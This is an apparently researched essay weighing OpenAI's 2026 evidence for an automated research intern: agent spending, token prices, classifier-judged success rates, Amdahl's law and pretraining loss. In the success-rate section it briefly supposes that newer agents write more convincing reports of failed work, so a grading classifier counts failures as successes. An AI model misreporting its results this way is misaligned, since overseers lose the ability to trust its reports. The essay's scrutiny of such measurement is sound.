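Because of the nearly twelvefold gap, the median is a poor guide to the total. In a group of 100, the ten heaviest users would account for at least $70,000 a day, and the 40 people between them and the median for at least $24,000. The average would therefore be at least $940, even if everyone in the bottom half used nothing. If the bottom half averaged $200 and the next 40 people $2,000, the top ten would account for at least 44% of the total. The heaviest users aren't necessarily twelve times as productive as the median researcher, since they may have work that suits agents better or use a more expensive model.

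Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 and $7,000 a day to $1.75 million. The investor Tunguz gets $2.5 million for the 90th percentile, which is about $7,000 a day for all 365 days of the year. Both calculations assume that August's daily figures hold all year, but those figures were rising fast. Tunguz puts the median in late March at $14 a day, which implies that it doubled about every 26 days until mid-August. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar rate by fitting curves whose growth rate can change at some date.

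### List price, cost and lost revenue

OpenAI doesn't explain why it uses API prices, but doing so has clear advantages. Its researchers use several models, and a token from a large model takes more computing than one from a small model. Prices give the large model's tokens more weight, which a simple token count wouldn't do. The prices are also public, and using them lets OpenAI keep its real costs secret.

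But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices. Three sources make the $600 sound like money the company paid out. Fortune described it as "computing costs", Udinmwen wrote of "compute bills" in November, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page lists Emberson's analysis under a title about "spending".

The list price has to cover the chips and electricity, and it normally includes a margin. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on running its models, against revenue of about $3.7 billion, which implies a margin of about 50%. At that margin, $600 of agent use would cost OpenAI about $300. The estimate is two years old and covers the whole business, including subscriptions, so it is only a rough guide to the margin on API use today.

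Many customers don't pay list prices either. Willison, in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, worked out that he had used $2,180 worth of tokens in 30 days on two subscriptions costing $200 in total. He found that large companies were paying API prices, though he had assumed they got similar discounts. So the list price is a fair guide to what a business would pay for the same tokens but greatly overstates what a heavy user with a subscription pays.

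Some of the model use in August may have had no list price. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, calling GPT-6 Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". Astra came out on 3 September, so if researchers used it in mid-August, OpenAI must have either assigned it a price or left it out of the total.

The agents' cost to OpenAI also depends on what else it could have done with the computing power. If the chips would otherwise have stood idle overnight, running agents on them costs little more than the electricity. If customers are waiting for capacity, OpenAI loses the revenue they would have brought in. The agents may also displace research, since Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments. Lost revenue has become a more pressing concern. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI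 Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was missing internal revenue targets and that executives had told staff to prioritize revenue growth.

### The October figures

In its November update, OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use in October at $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. That is four times the mid-August figure. Over roughly the same two months, the agents' average running time grew by a factor of only 1.8 to 2.6, depending on how OpenAI counted days, so an hour of agent time probably became more expensive. But the dollar figure is a median and the running time is an average, so part of the difference could come from ordinary researchers catching up with the heaviest users.

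Udinmwen reports that researchers were using "up to $23,000 a day", which is probably the 90th percentile again rather than the maximum. In August, a tenth of researchers were already above $7,000, and the median then quadrupled, so the heaviest user had probably passed $23,000 by October. If the figure is the 90th percentile, the gap between heavy and median users had narrowed slightly, from nearly twelvefold to just under tenfold.

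### What $2,400 buys in tokens

Developers pay different prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. They also get a large discount on text the model has already processed, known as cached input. The discount matters a lot for agents, because the model receives the whole history of the job again at every step, including the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its commands.

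OpenAI cut these prices when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). The new prices per million tokens were $8 for input and $40 for output, both down 20%, and $0.40 for cached input, down 60%, so GPT-6 Astra cost $10, $50 and $1 in October.

Suppose an agent has a history of 100,000 tokens. At each step it rereads that history, reads 1,500 new tokens and writes 500. At October's prices, each step costs 14 cents, so $2,400 pays for about 17,000 steps.

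| Kind of text | Tokens per step | Price per million tokens | Cost per step | Tokens in $2,400 of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reread history | 100,000 | $1 | 10 cents | 1.7 billion |
| New input | 1,500 | $10 | 1.5 cents | 26 million |
| Output | 500 | $50 | 2.5 cents | 8.6 million |

In this example, 71% of the money is spent on rereading and 18% on the agent's output. Real jobs vary, but the total cost can depend more on how much history an agent rereads than on how much it writes. The 8.6 million tokens of output still come to several million words a day, far more than one researcher could read.

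The same 17,000 steps would cost about $1,230 at November's prices. If OpenAI values future use at the prices in effect at the time, a researcher whose agents did the same work in December as in October would appear to have cut their use by almost half.

### Agents and salaries

In the November post, OpenAI also compares agent use with the cost of human labour. The result depends heavily on whose pay is used. Epoch AI's rough estimates of AI researchers' annual pay run from about $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a few stars. The median researcher's agent use, at $600,000 a year, equals the pay of twelve postdoctoral researchers or about a fiftieth of one star's.

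The comparison also sets salaries, which OpenAI pays in full, against list prices for the agents' work. If OpenAI's margin were 50%, the $600,000 of agent work would cost it about $300,000.

Even a comparison of real costs would have the same limit as a comparison of agent hours with human hours. If OpenAI spent as much on agents as on salaries, that wouldn't mean agents did half the work.

### Trading colleagues for agents

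OpenAI also asked 101 staff what share of their team they would hypothetically give up in return for three months with frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, The Rundown AI reports.

Taken literally, this means a team of ten would give up four people and expect the other six, with agents, to do at least as much as all ten would without agents. Each of the six would have to be about 1.67 times as productive. This assumes that the four are away for the same three months and that the team would otherwise have no agents. If the four never came back, three months of access would have to be worth far more. If the team could still use last year's agents, the 1.67 would measure only the benefit of the newer ones.

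The respondent might also imagine losing the four least productive people. If those four do only 20% of the team's work, the other six need to be 1.25 times as productive to make up for them.

The bigger weakness is that nobody had to make the trade. A respondent could answer 40% without losing a colleague or taking over anyone's work. The respondents were also judging their own employer's technology. And they had arranged their work around agents, so they may have been thinking of the disruption of suddenly losing them. A team that had never had agents would have other ways of getting things done.

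The answer does show that people who use the agents every day think highly of them, and a median near zero would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim. But OpenAI would provide far better evidence if it let team leaders exchange part of their hiring budget for computing and reported how many did.

### How spending can rise without more work

A researcher can spend more on the same job by using a more expensive model. On a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about $4 per task and scored 62, according to 凤凰网, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol averaged $1.01 and scored 57. Switching from Sol to Astra would therefore cost about four times as much for the same number of tasks. The work might be better, but hardly four times better. This trade-off is common. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the progress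 on advanced benchmarks had required more costly models.

Longer reasoning has a similar effect. Models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers pay for it as output. At October's prices, the reasoning for a single bug fix costs $1 if the model uses 20,000 tokens and 25 cents if it uses 5,000.

GPT-6.2 Astra also has a mode that runs up to 4.5 times as fast for three times the price. A researcher who isn't billed has little reason to choose the slower mode or the smaller model, or to stop an agent that isn't making progress.

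Agents can also get stuck at great expense. The developer Theo Browne used OpenAI's earlier models to try to rewrite a compiler (a program that translates code) in another programming language. The attempt cost more than $300,000 and made no progress. Claude Opus, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, finished the job in two weeks for about $20,000. Measuring work by spending would count the failed attempt about fifteen times as much as the successful one.

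### Why spending is still worth tracking

Higher prices alone can't explain the growth in OpenAI's figures. The median rose about 170-fold, from $14 a day in late March to $2,400 in October. Astra's list prices for input and output were five times Sol's in October, so if every researcher had switched from a model priced like Sol to one priced like Astra, a 34-fold increase would still be unexplained. Token counts, which don't depend on prices, also rose. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Longer reasoning probably accounts for some of that increase, but researchers were very likely also giving agents much more to do.

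The rise in the median is more informative than a rise in the total would be, because a few enthusiasts can't raise the median by themselves. At least half of the researchers must have been using agents heavily by October.

OpenAI pays for the agents its researchers use for free. At a 50% margin, the median researcher's use would cost it about $300,000 a year, and a company short of revenue could cap that use if its managers thought most of it was wasted. Outside businesses provide a harder test because they pay list prices from their own budgets. If they keep spending more on the same agents, that will be better evidence of the agents' value than free use by OpenAI's researchers.

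## Checking which tasks the agents do and how often they succeed

An agent can run for hours and use thousands of dollars' worth of tokens without finishing its job. OpenAI's figures on which tasks its researchers give to agents, and how often the agents succeed, match its definition of a research intern much more closely than figures on running time or token use do. AI laboratories often say that their research is speeding up, but *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (2026), an article on a South Korean forum for AI developers, points out that they rarely publish success rates for tasks of different lengths.

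### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

OpenAI sorted the agents' work using a list of tasks from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). Denain, Kwon and Ho wrote the paper because they wanted a better basis for forecasting when AI will automate AI research. Forecasters usually extend a trend in an easily measured quantity, such as computing power or benchmark scores. But a rising benchmark score doesn't show how much of a researcher's job AI can do. A benchmark might test whether a model can retrain a small, old language model, while a researcher might have to coordinate five projects in a million lines of code with no clear criterion for success.

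Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs down into tasks. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", but the tasks it lists for that job are too vague to help. The first, "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", covers nearly everything a programmer does. So Epoch AI wrote a more detailed list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. The table applies this list to the earlier example, in which a researcher tests whether filtering a model's training text improves its mathematics.

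| Category | What it covers | In the filtering example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue and where to put resources | Choosing to test the filter at all |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Choosing the three variants |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the filter and producing the filtered text |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users | Training the small models and fixing crashes |
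| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment and outside work | Finding out why the gain is only half a point |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Writing up the results |

Each category contains narrower groups of tasks. "Run" has groups for keeping computing clusters healthy, keeping models available to users, and monitoring runs. Monitoring means watching training and evaluations as they happen, catching problems and getting the run back on course. Epoch AI split a task in two if it thought AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. It went into more detail on tasks that need research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about them.

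Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction, and the human makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request, while a human supervises, corrects and approves the work. At 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. OpenAI's research intern works "under human direction", so it could be a 3 or a 4 and doesn't have to be a 5.

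Denain, Kwon and Ho call the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. They also acknowledge that AI systems might eventually do research in ways that look nothing like current human work, which would make the list misleading. This matters little for sorting OpenAI's records from 2026, because people were still assigning the work.

### What researchers gave to the agents

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' tokens into Epoch AI's categories and found that every category grew between January and August 2026. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and run monitoring grew notably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents wrote.

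OpenAI has some evidence from outside its token records that agents help with technical problems. Several of its teams have held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Fewer people now come, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers also post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and as far as OpenAI knows, they haven't moved to another channel run by people. OpenAI calls part of this anecdotal, but it is fairly good evidence, because researchers would presumably go back to their colleagues if the agents were no use.

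The small share for planning is harder to interpret, because an important decision may take very little text. An agent might write 500 tokens recommending one experiment over another, then 50,000 tokens of code to run it. Planning would be only about 1% of its output, even though it determined which experiment the code was for. So the token share can't measure how much agents influence the direction of research, although it is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the priorities. Output tokens probably understate monitoring too, since an agent watching a training run reads long logs and may write only a line or two.

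### How OpenAI judged success

OpenAI measured success with an "agentic classifier", its term for an AI agent that examines records of other agents' work and sorts them by outcome. It grouped the tasks by difficulty, using an estimate of how long each would take a human, and tracked the success rate in each group from January to July. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In its chart of success over time, it also left out any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

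METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already measured task difficulty by human time in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It defined a model's time horizon as the time people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR timed people with relevant expertise on its tasks and found a horizon of about 110 minutes for leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3. OpenAI instead estimated how long people would take. Timing people on thousands of everyday jobs would have been impractical, but the estimates may be wrong. If tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group would take a person only two or three hours, the agents' success on them is less impressive.

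Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 30 clearly failed and 40 were uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Many of the uncertain cases are probably open-ended research, because it is hard to tell whether an exploratory analysis "worked". The published rates therefore mostly describe tasks with a clear result. That suits a definition limited to well-defined tasks, but it makes the rates a poor guide to research in general.

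The minimum of 50 sessions removes the noisiest points, but the rest are still noisy. If agents truly succeed on 35% of tasks, a random sample of 50 will give a rate between about 22% and 48% 95 times out of 100.

The classifier will also make mistakes, and the September post doesn't give an error rate. OpenAI acknowledges that measures like this are complex to develop and validate. If the classifier recognised 95% of real successes but also passed 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds on 29% of tasks would appear to succeed on 35%. Constant error rates couldn't produce a rising trend. But newer models may write more convincing reports of failed work, and the classifier would then pass more failures, making success appear to rise.

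Some failures become apparent only later. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI published mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A classifier that checked them on the first day might well have counted all three as successes.

### How often agents finish alone

Using this method, OpenAI found that success rates generally rose from January to July, although people had intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

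For its November post, OpenAI updated the method and reported unassisted successes, meaning tasks that an agent finished without intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two groups of tasks.

| Estimated human time | Unassisted success, March 2026 | Unassisted success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
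| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

From March to October, the agents' unassisted success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. Their rate on the longer tasks rose from 57% to 76% of their rate on the shorter ones. In October, they still failed or needed help with more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

Tejal Patwardhan's figure of more than a third for "day-long" tasks probably refers to the four-to-eight-hour group. If so, some of those tasks would take a person only half a day.

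An agent that doesn't finish alone may still finish with help. Let *U* be the share of tasks that agents complete unassisted, and let *i* be the share of all successes that involved an intervention. The total success rate, with or without help, is

*U* ÷ (1 − *i*)

If researchers stepped in on just over half of the successful tasks (*i*), as in the September post, the total success rate was a little more than twice the unassisted rate, which would be above 26% for four-to-eight-hour tasks in March. In October, it would be about 70% if researchers still stepped in on half of the successful tasks, and 50% if they stepped in on 30%. These estimates are rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two posts, but total success in October was probably well above the 35% that agents achieved alone.

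Researchers' habits affect the unassisted rate too. Someone watching a single agent may correct it after ten minutes, even if it would have found its own mistake after fifteen. The same person running six agents may not notice the mistake, so the agent fixes it alone and the task counts as an unassisted success, although the model is no better. OpenAI's researchers ran more agents at once as the year went on, so less attentive supervision could explain part of the increase. The effect is limited, because an agent that needs the correction will fail without it.

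### Monitoring runs and writing inference code

Agents are much better at some kinds of research work than others. According to EconoTimes, between 1 August and 18 October they succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, which means running trained models to answer users' requests. OpenAI's November post is subtitled *The jagged frontier*, a common name for this unevenness in AI's abilities.

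Udinmwen's article overstates the failure rate when it describes agents as failing 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The 75% also includes tasks that an agent finished after a human stepped in. If agents finished 25% of the tasks with help, for example, they would have failed only 50%.

A large gap between the two kinds of work is plausible. A training run produces a steady stream of measurements, and many problems show up as a crash or a sudden jump. Inference code has to produce correct answers quickly while dividing the work among many chips. A change that passes a small test may still be slow or wrong when thousands of people use it.

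The 79% may be less impressive than it sounds. If three quarters of the runs had no problems, an agent that always reported no problems would be right 75% of the time. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent in charge overnight would want to know how many real problems it caught and how often it raised false alarms.

### How a change of tasks can raise the average

Because success varies so much between kinds of work, the average can rise simply because researchers give agents different tasks. Say agents succeed on 60% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks, and neither rate ever changes. If researchers assign equal numbers of each, the overall success rate is

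0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

If they switch to 80% monitoring and 20% coding, it becomes

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

Success has risen by 12 percentage points, but the agents haven't got better at anything.

According to EconoTimes, OpenAI similarly cautioned that its November figures don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents. The mix of tasks probably did shift in a way that raises the average, since monitoring runs were among the kinds of work that grew notably between January and August.

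This shift is unlikely to explain the whole increase. With fixed success rates of 60% and 20%, monitoring would have to grow from 7.5% to 65% of all tasks for the average to rise from 23% to 46%. That is hard to believe over seven months, since writing code was the largest category in January and kept growing. But researchers may also have learned which coding tasks agents are good at and assigned more of those, which a breakdown by kind of work wouldn't show. The agents would then be more useful because researchers had become better at choosing tasks for them.

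The mix of tasks can also shift towards harder work, because researchers trust agents with more as the agents improve. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. If researchers assigned harder three-hour tasks in October than in March, the agents improved more than the figures show.

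Statisticians adjust for a changing mix of tasks by averaging October's success rates for each kind of task using March's proportions. For example, agents might improve from 50% to 60% on monitoring and from 10% to 20% on coding, while monitoring grows from half of the tasks to 80%. The overall success rate would then rise from 30% to 52%. With March's proportions it would rise only to 40%, so better performance would account for 10 of the 22 points. A more direct test would be to give October's models the tasks researchers assigned in March and mark both sets of results in the same way.

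### What researchers think of the agents' work

OpenAI also interviewed researchers. According to The Rundown AI's summary, they criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", meaning poor-quality material that AI produces in bulk.

Both complaints could be true even as success rates rise. An agent might fix a bug with 400 lines of code when 20 would have done. A classifier could reasonably count this as a success because the bug is gone, but someone will have to maintain the 400 lines. An agent with poor judgement might run all ten experiments on its list correctly without noticing that the first result made the other nine pointless. Success rates also weight every task equally, so making a chart nobody needed counts as much as finding the fault holding up a major training run.

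In the interviews, the researchers also credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

Agents probably contributed to the thinking behind one of OpenAI's main models in 2026, but it isn't clear how much. An agent might have "helped" by proposing a new method, or by running the analysis in which a researcher noticed something. People also forget who suggested what, especially after a long exchange with a model. The two releases were only about two months apart, so the apparent change may partly reflect which ideas came up in the interviews. OpenAI's definition of a research intern doesn't require it to contribute ideas, so this evidence is more relevant to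 the 2028 goal.

### Whether the success rates support the claim

The most demanding part of OpenAI's definition, tasks of a "few days", seems to have no published success rate. A few days means at least 16 working hours, and the published rates appear to stop at eight-hour tasks. The text of the September post gives no rate for anything longer, and neither do the reports of the November post by EconoTimes and The Rundown AI.

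One reason may be that OpenAI had too little data. If fewer than 50 researchers gave agents multi-day tasks in a given period, the September chart would have left those tasks out, even if the agents did well on them.

Success rates on shorter tasks can be used to roughly estimate those on longer ones. In October, unassisted success was about a quarter lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. If each further doubling in length had the same effect, agents would finish about 27% of 8-to-16-hour tasks and about 20% of 16-to-32-hour tasks without help. The real decline could be steeper, because longer tasks tend to be less well defined, or gentler, if researchers hand over long tasks only when they expect the agent to succeed.

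Even a 20% rate of unassisted success wouldn't refute OpenAI's claim, because its definition allows human direction. Human interns may also need a suggestion on the second day of a project. Success with a modest amount of help would be a fairer test than unassisted success.

On the lenient reading described earlier, which requires only one success, OpenAI very probably had its intern by September. Agents were finishing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, so it would be surprising if none had completed a three-day task with help. The success rates are still far too low to meet the strict reading.

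The middle reading is closest to what people usually expect of an intern. It requires agents to complete more than half of three-day tasks with a little help. If total success on four-to-eight-hour tasks was between 50% and 70% in October, and fell by a quarter each time task length doubled, it would have been between 29% and 41% on tasks of 16 to 32 hours. By that estimate, OpenAI hadn't reached this standard by October, a month after it made the claim. The estimate depends on guesses about how often researchers stepped in and how quickly success declines with task length. OpenAI could replace both guesses with data.

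Epoch AI, an institute outside OpenAI, also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its own work. Its report of 17 November, which appears in *Our latest work*, found that none met its standard for an employee. Not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did, though they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because the standard for an employee is higher than for an intern, and Epoch AI studies AI models rather than training them. But GPT-6.2 Astra was newer than the model OpenAI had just released when it announced its intern.

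## Telling more activity from faster progress

Agents that finish more of their tasks don't necessarily speed up research. Pachocki's original goal required agents that do, and testing for this means measuring how much research gets done rather than how active the agents are. The two are easy to confuse. Fortune, for example, described the agents' running time as "research output".

OpenAI's September post also covered code, experiments and requests for help, which are closer to output. OpenAI said researchers were contributing code faster and running more experiments, but called measures such as the amount of code "hard to interpret because their relationship to research progress is uncertain".

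### Code

By November, the number of lines of code changed per contributor had risen about eightfold, according to *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a LessWrong user's reading of OpenAI's charts. Grendel1209 doubts, with good reason, that this makes anyone eight times as productive. If agents use four times as many lines as a person would for the same change, an eightfold rise in lines means only twice as many changes. An agent that renames a function in a thousand files also changes thousands of lines without altering what the program does.

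Data from outside OpenAI show a similar gap. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases. Before releasing code, someone has to review it, test it and decide it is worth having. Releases are also a crude measure, since each one might now contain more improvements. But the finding suggests that an eightfold rise in code means much less than an eightfold rise in useful software.

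### Experiments

OpenAI has tracked the number of experiments per active experimenter since January 2025, and it reached a record in August 2026. The number rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI concedes that its available computing power also grew significantly, which would have let researchers run more experiments even without agents.

Researchers may also be choosing their experiments less carefully. Someone who can launch a run with one sentence might try ten settings, where they would once have thought for an hour and tried the best two. They would run five times as many experiments but might learn no more. In August, safety restrictions also shifted some computing from Astra, OpenAI's largest model line, to other models. If the experiments on those models were smaller, the same chips could run more of them.

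Counting only "active experimenters" can also make the average rise while the total number of experiments falls. Suppose 40 people each run six experiments a week and another ten each run one, for an average of five. If those ten stop running experiments, they are no longer counted, so the average rises to six although the total has fallen from 250 to 240.

Grendel1209 writes that by November the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled out, while agent use was still climbing steeply. This is consistent with the August record, because a number can be at its highest and barely growing. But it suggests that running agents for longer had stopped adding many experiments. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against a large speed-up at OpenAI. It is fairly good evidence, though agents could still be helping researchers design better experiments or learn more from the results.

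### Requests for help

OpenAI's researchers are also asking their colleagues for technical help less often. OpenAI wrote that only one team had stopped its office hours, so that it could work on other improvements to its systems. Some press reports said that several teams had.

Agents are a likely cause of the decline in questions posted to OpenAI's support channel. But better infrastructure would also reduce the number of questions, and researchers may be asking colleagues in private messages, which OpenAI's count would miss. Even if agents answer all the missing questions, the decline mainly measures how much less time researchers spend stuck. It doesn't show whether their experiments were worth running.

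### Amdahl's law

Research can speed up much less than the tasks that agents do. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument about computers: speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and agents make 60% of the work go five times as fast. Those 60 hours shrink to 12, but the other 40 remain. The project now takes 52 hours, so it goes about 1.9 times as fast overall.

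| How much faster the automated part becomes | Whole project if 60% is automated | Whole project if 90% is automated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 times | 2.2 times | 5.3 times |
| Instant | 2.5 times | 10 times |

If agents can do only 60% of the work, making them twice as fast again adds little. Automating some of the remaining 40%, such as deciding what to test and judging the results, would help more. Researchers can also partly get around the limit by choosing projects that suit agents. On projects that are 90% code and debugging, they will speed up more than the 60% column shows, though those projects may be less valuable.

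OpenAI expects this kind of bottleneck in its own research. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academic scientists, also warns that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks. Yet 98% of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster.

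### How researchers spend their time

Amdahl's law also predicts how researchers' time should shift. In the 100-hour project, the work that agents can't speed up takes 40% of the time without agents and 77% with them (40 of 52 hours). Dividing 77% by 40% gives 1.9, the same as the speed-up. So a record of how researchers spent their time before and after they began using agents could in principle show how much faster they work.

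OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers' daily work had changed substantially and that they now used agents throughout the day. In November it added data on how they spend their time. OpenAI lists these under "Inputs", which is sensible, because a change in how researchers spend their time can be misleading on its own. Suppose the agents' results take an extra 20 hours to check. The project then needs 60 hours of human work and 12 of automated work, or 72 in total. The share of time spent on human work has risen to 83%. Judging by that share, the project would seem to be 2.1 times as fast as before, but it is only 1.4 times as fast.

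### When computing is the limit

Amdahl's law in this form counts only working time, but experiments also need chips. Suppose a team has enough computing power for 20 experiments a week and its researchers can prepare 10. If agents let them prepare 40, the team can still run only 20. Preparation is four times as fast, but the number of experiments has only doubled. Preparing experiments even faster would not let the team run more of them, unless it made each one smaller.

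A team that is already short of computing power can still benefit from agents. If a quarter of its 20 weekly experiments fail because of bugs, agents that catch every bug before launch would raise its useful results from 15 to 20 a week, a gain of a third, without any change in the number of experiments. Agents might also help researchers drop bad ideas before spending computing power on them. Counting experiments would miss both benefits.

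A shortage of computing power is the most likely reason that experiments per researcher levelled out while code and agent use kept growing. OpenAI calls computing a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. To check this explanation, an outsider would need to know how long experiments wait for chips and how much computing power each experiment uses.

### OpenAI's capability index

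If research really is faster, OpenAI's models should eventually improve faster too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines benchmark results into one score for comparing models over time. OpenAI keeps an internal version, which it reports in its November post and in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the system card.

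The ECI gives little sign that OpenAI's models began to improve faster in 2026. On the public version, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI describes this rise as linear and puts the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page on LessWrong, finds that progress in OpenAI's own models also sped up once, in 2024, and has followed a roughly straight line since. METR's researchers also treat the ECI as still on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on a METR research note of 5 December.

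The rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and nostalgebraist points out that agents weren't good enough then to have caused it. So even a clear acceleration in 2026 wouldn't show that agents were responsible.

The lack of a speedup in Epoch AI's index doesn't show that agents are useless. Further gains may be getting harder to find, in which case OpenAI would have to do more research each year just to keep progress steady. The index is also too imprecise to show a recent change. The 90% confidence interval for o3, one of OpenAI's 2025 models, runs from about 145 to 149, while two months of progress at the usual rate of 14 points a year adds only 2.3 points. But six months at twice that rate would add 14 points instead of 7, which should be visible.

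Higher scores on the index may also overstate how much more useful agents have become in research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's November data with estimates, based on ECI scores, of how long a task a model can do. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the predicted length is 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work. But the 80% standard exaggerates the gap if some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth were, even a perfect agent would complete only 80%.

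### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has published one measure of its models that did speed up sharply in 2026. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average over *N* tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability *p* that it gave to each correct token:

loss = −(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ log *p*

A lower loss means better predictions. In November, Pachocki published the loss for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's codebase that the company had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity fell by 2% a year before the break and by 14% a year after it.

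This is better evidence of progress than any count of agent hours, because it measures the models the research produced. But it doesn't mean research became seven times as fast, because a lower loss can also come from training a bigger model for longer.

The timing makes it hard to credit the agents. The break came in February, and the models released around then must have been in training earlier, when OpenAI's researchers made only modest use of agents. Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated human research at once and had plenty of spare computing for larger runs. gw cites a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that a model of about March 2026 brought together two years of research. gw doesn't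 claim to have proved this account, but it explains the start of the break better than agents do. Agents may have helped to keep the loss falling later in the year.

Part of the break might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, although OpenAI admits its sample of text was small.

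Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it towards whatever scores well. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which published its own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. For example, GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the gain to RL.

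This explains how the ECI could rise before 2026 while loss hardly moved. It is harder to explain why loss then fell so fast without a matching jump in the ECI. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model might predict text much better than its predecessor but gain less from reasoning at length, so its benchmark scores would rise only at the usual rate. Techkoll reports that this is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

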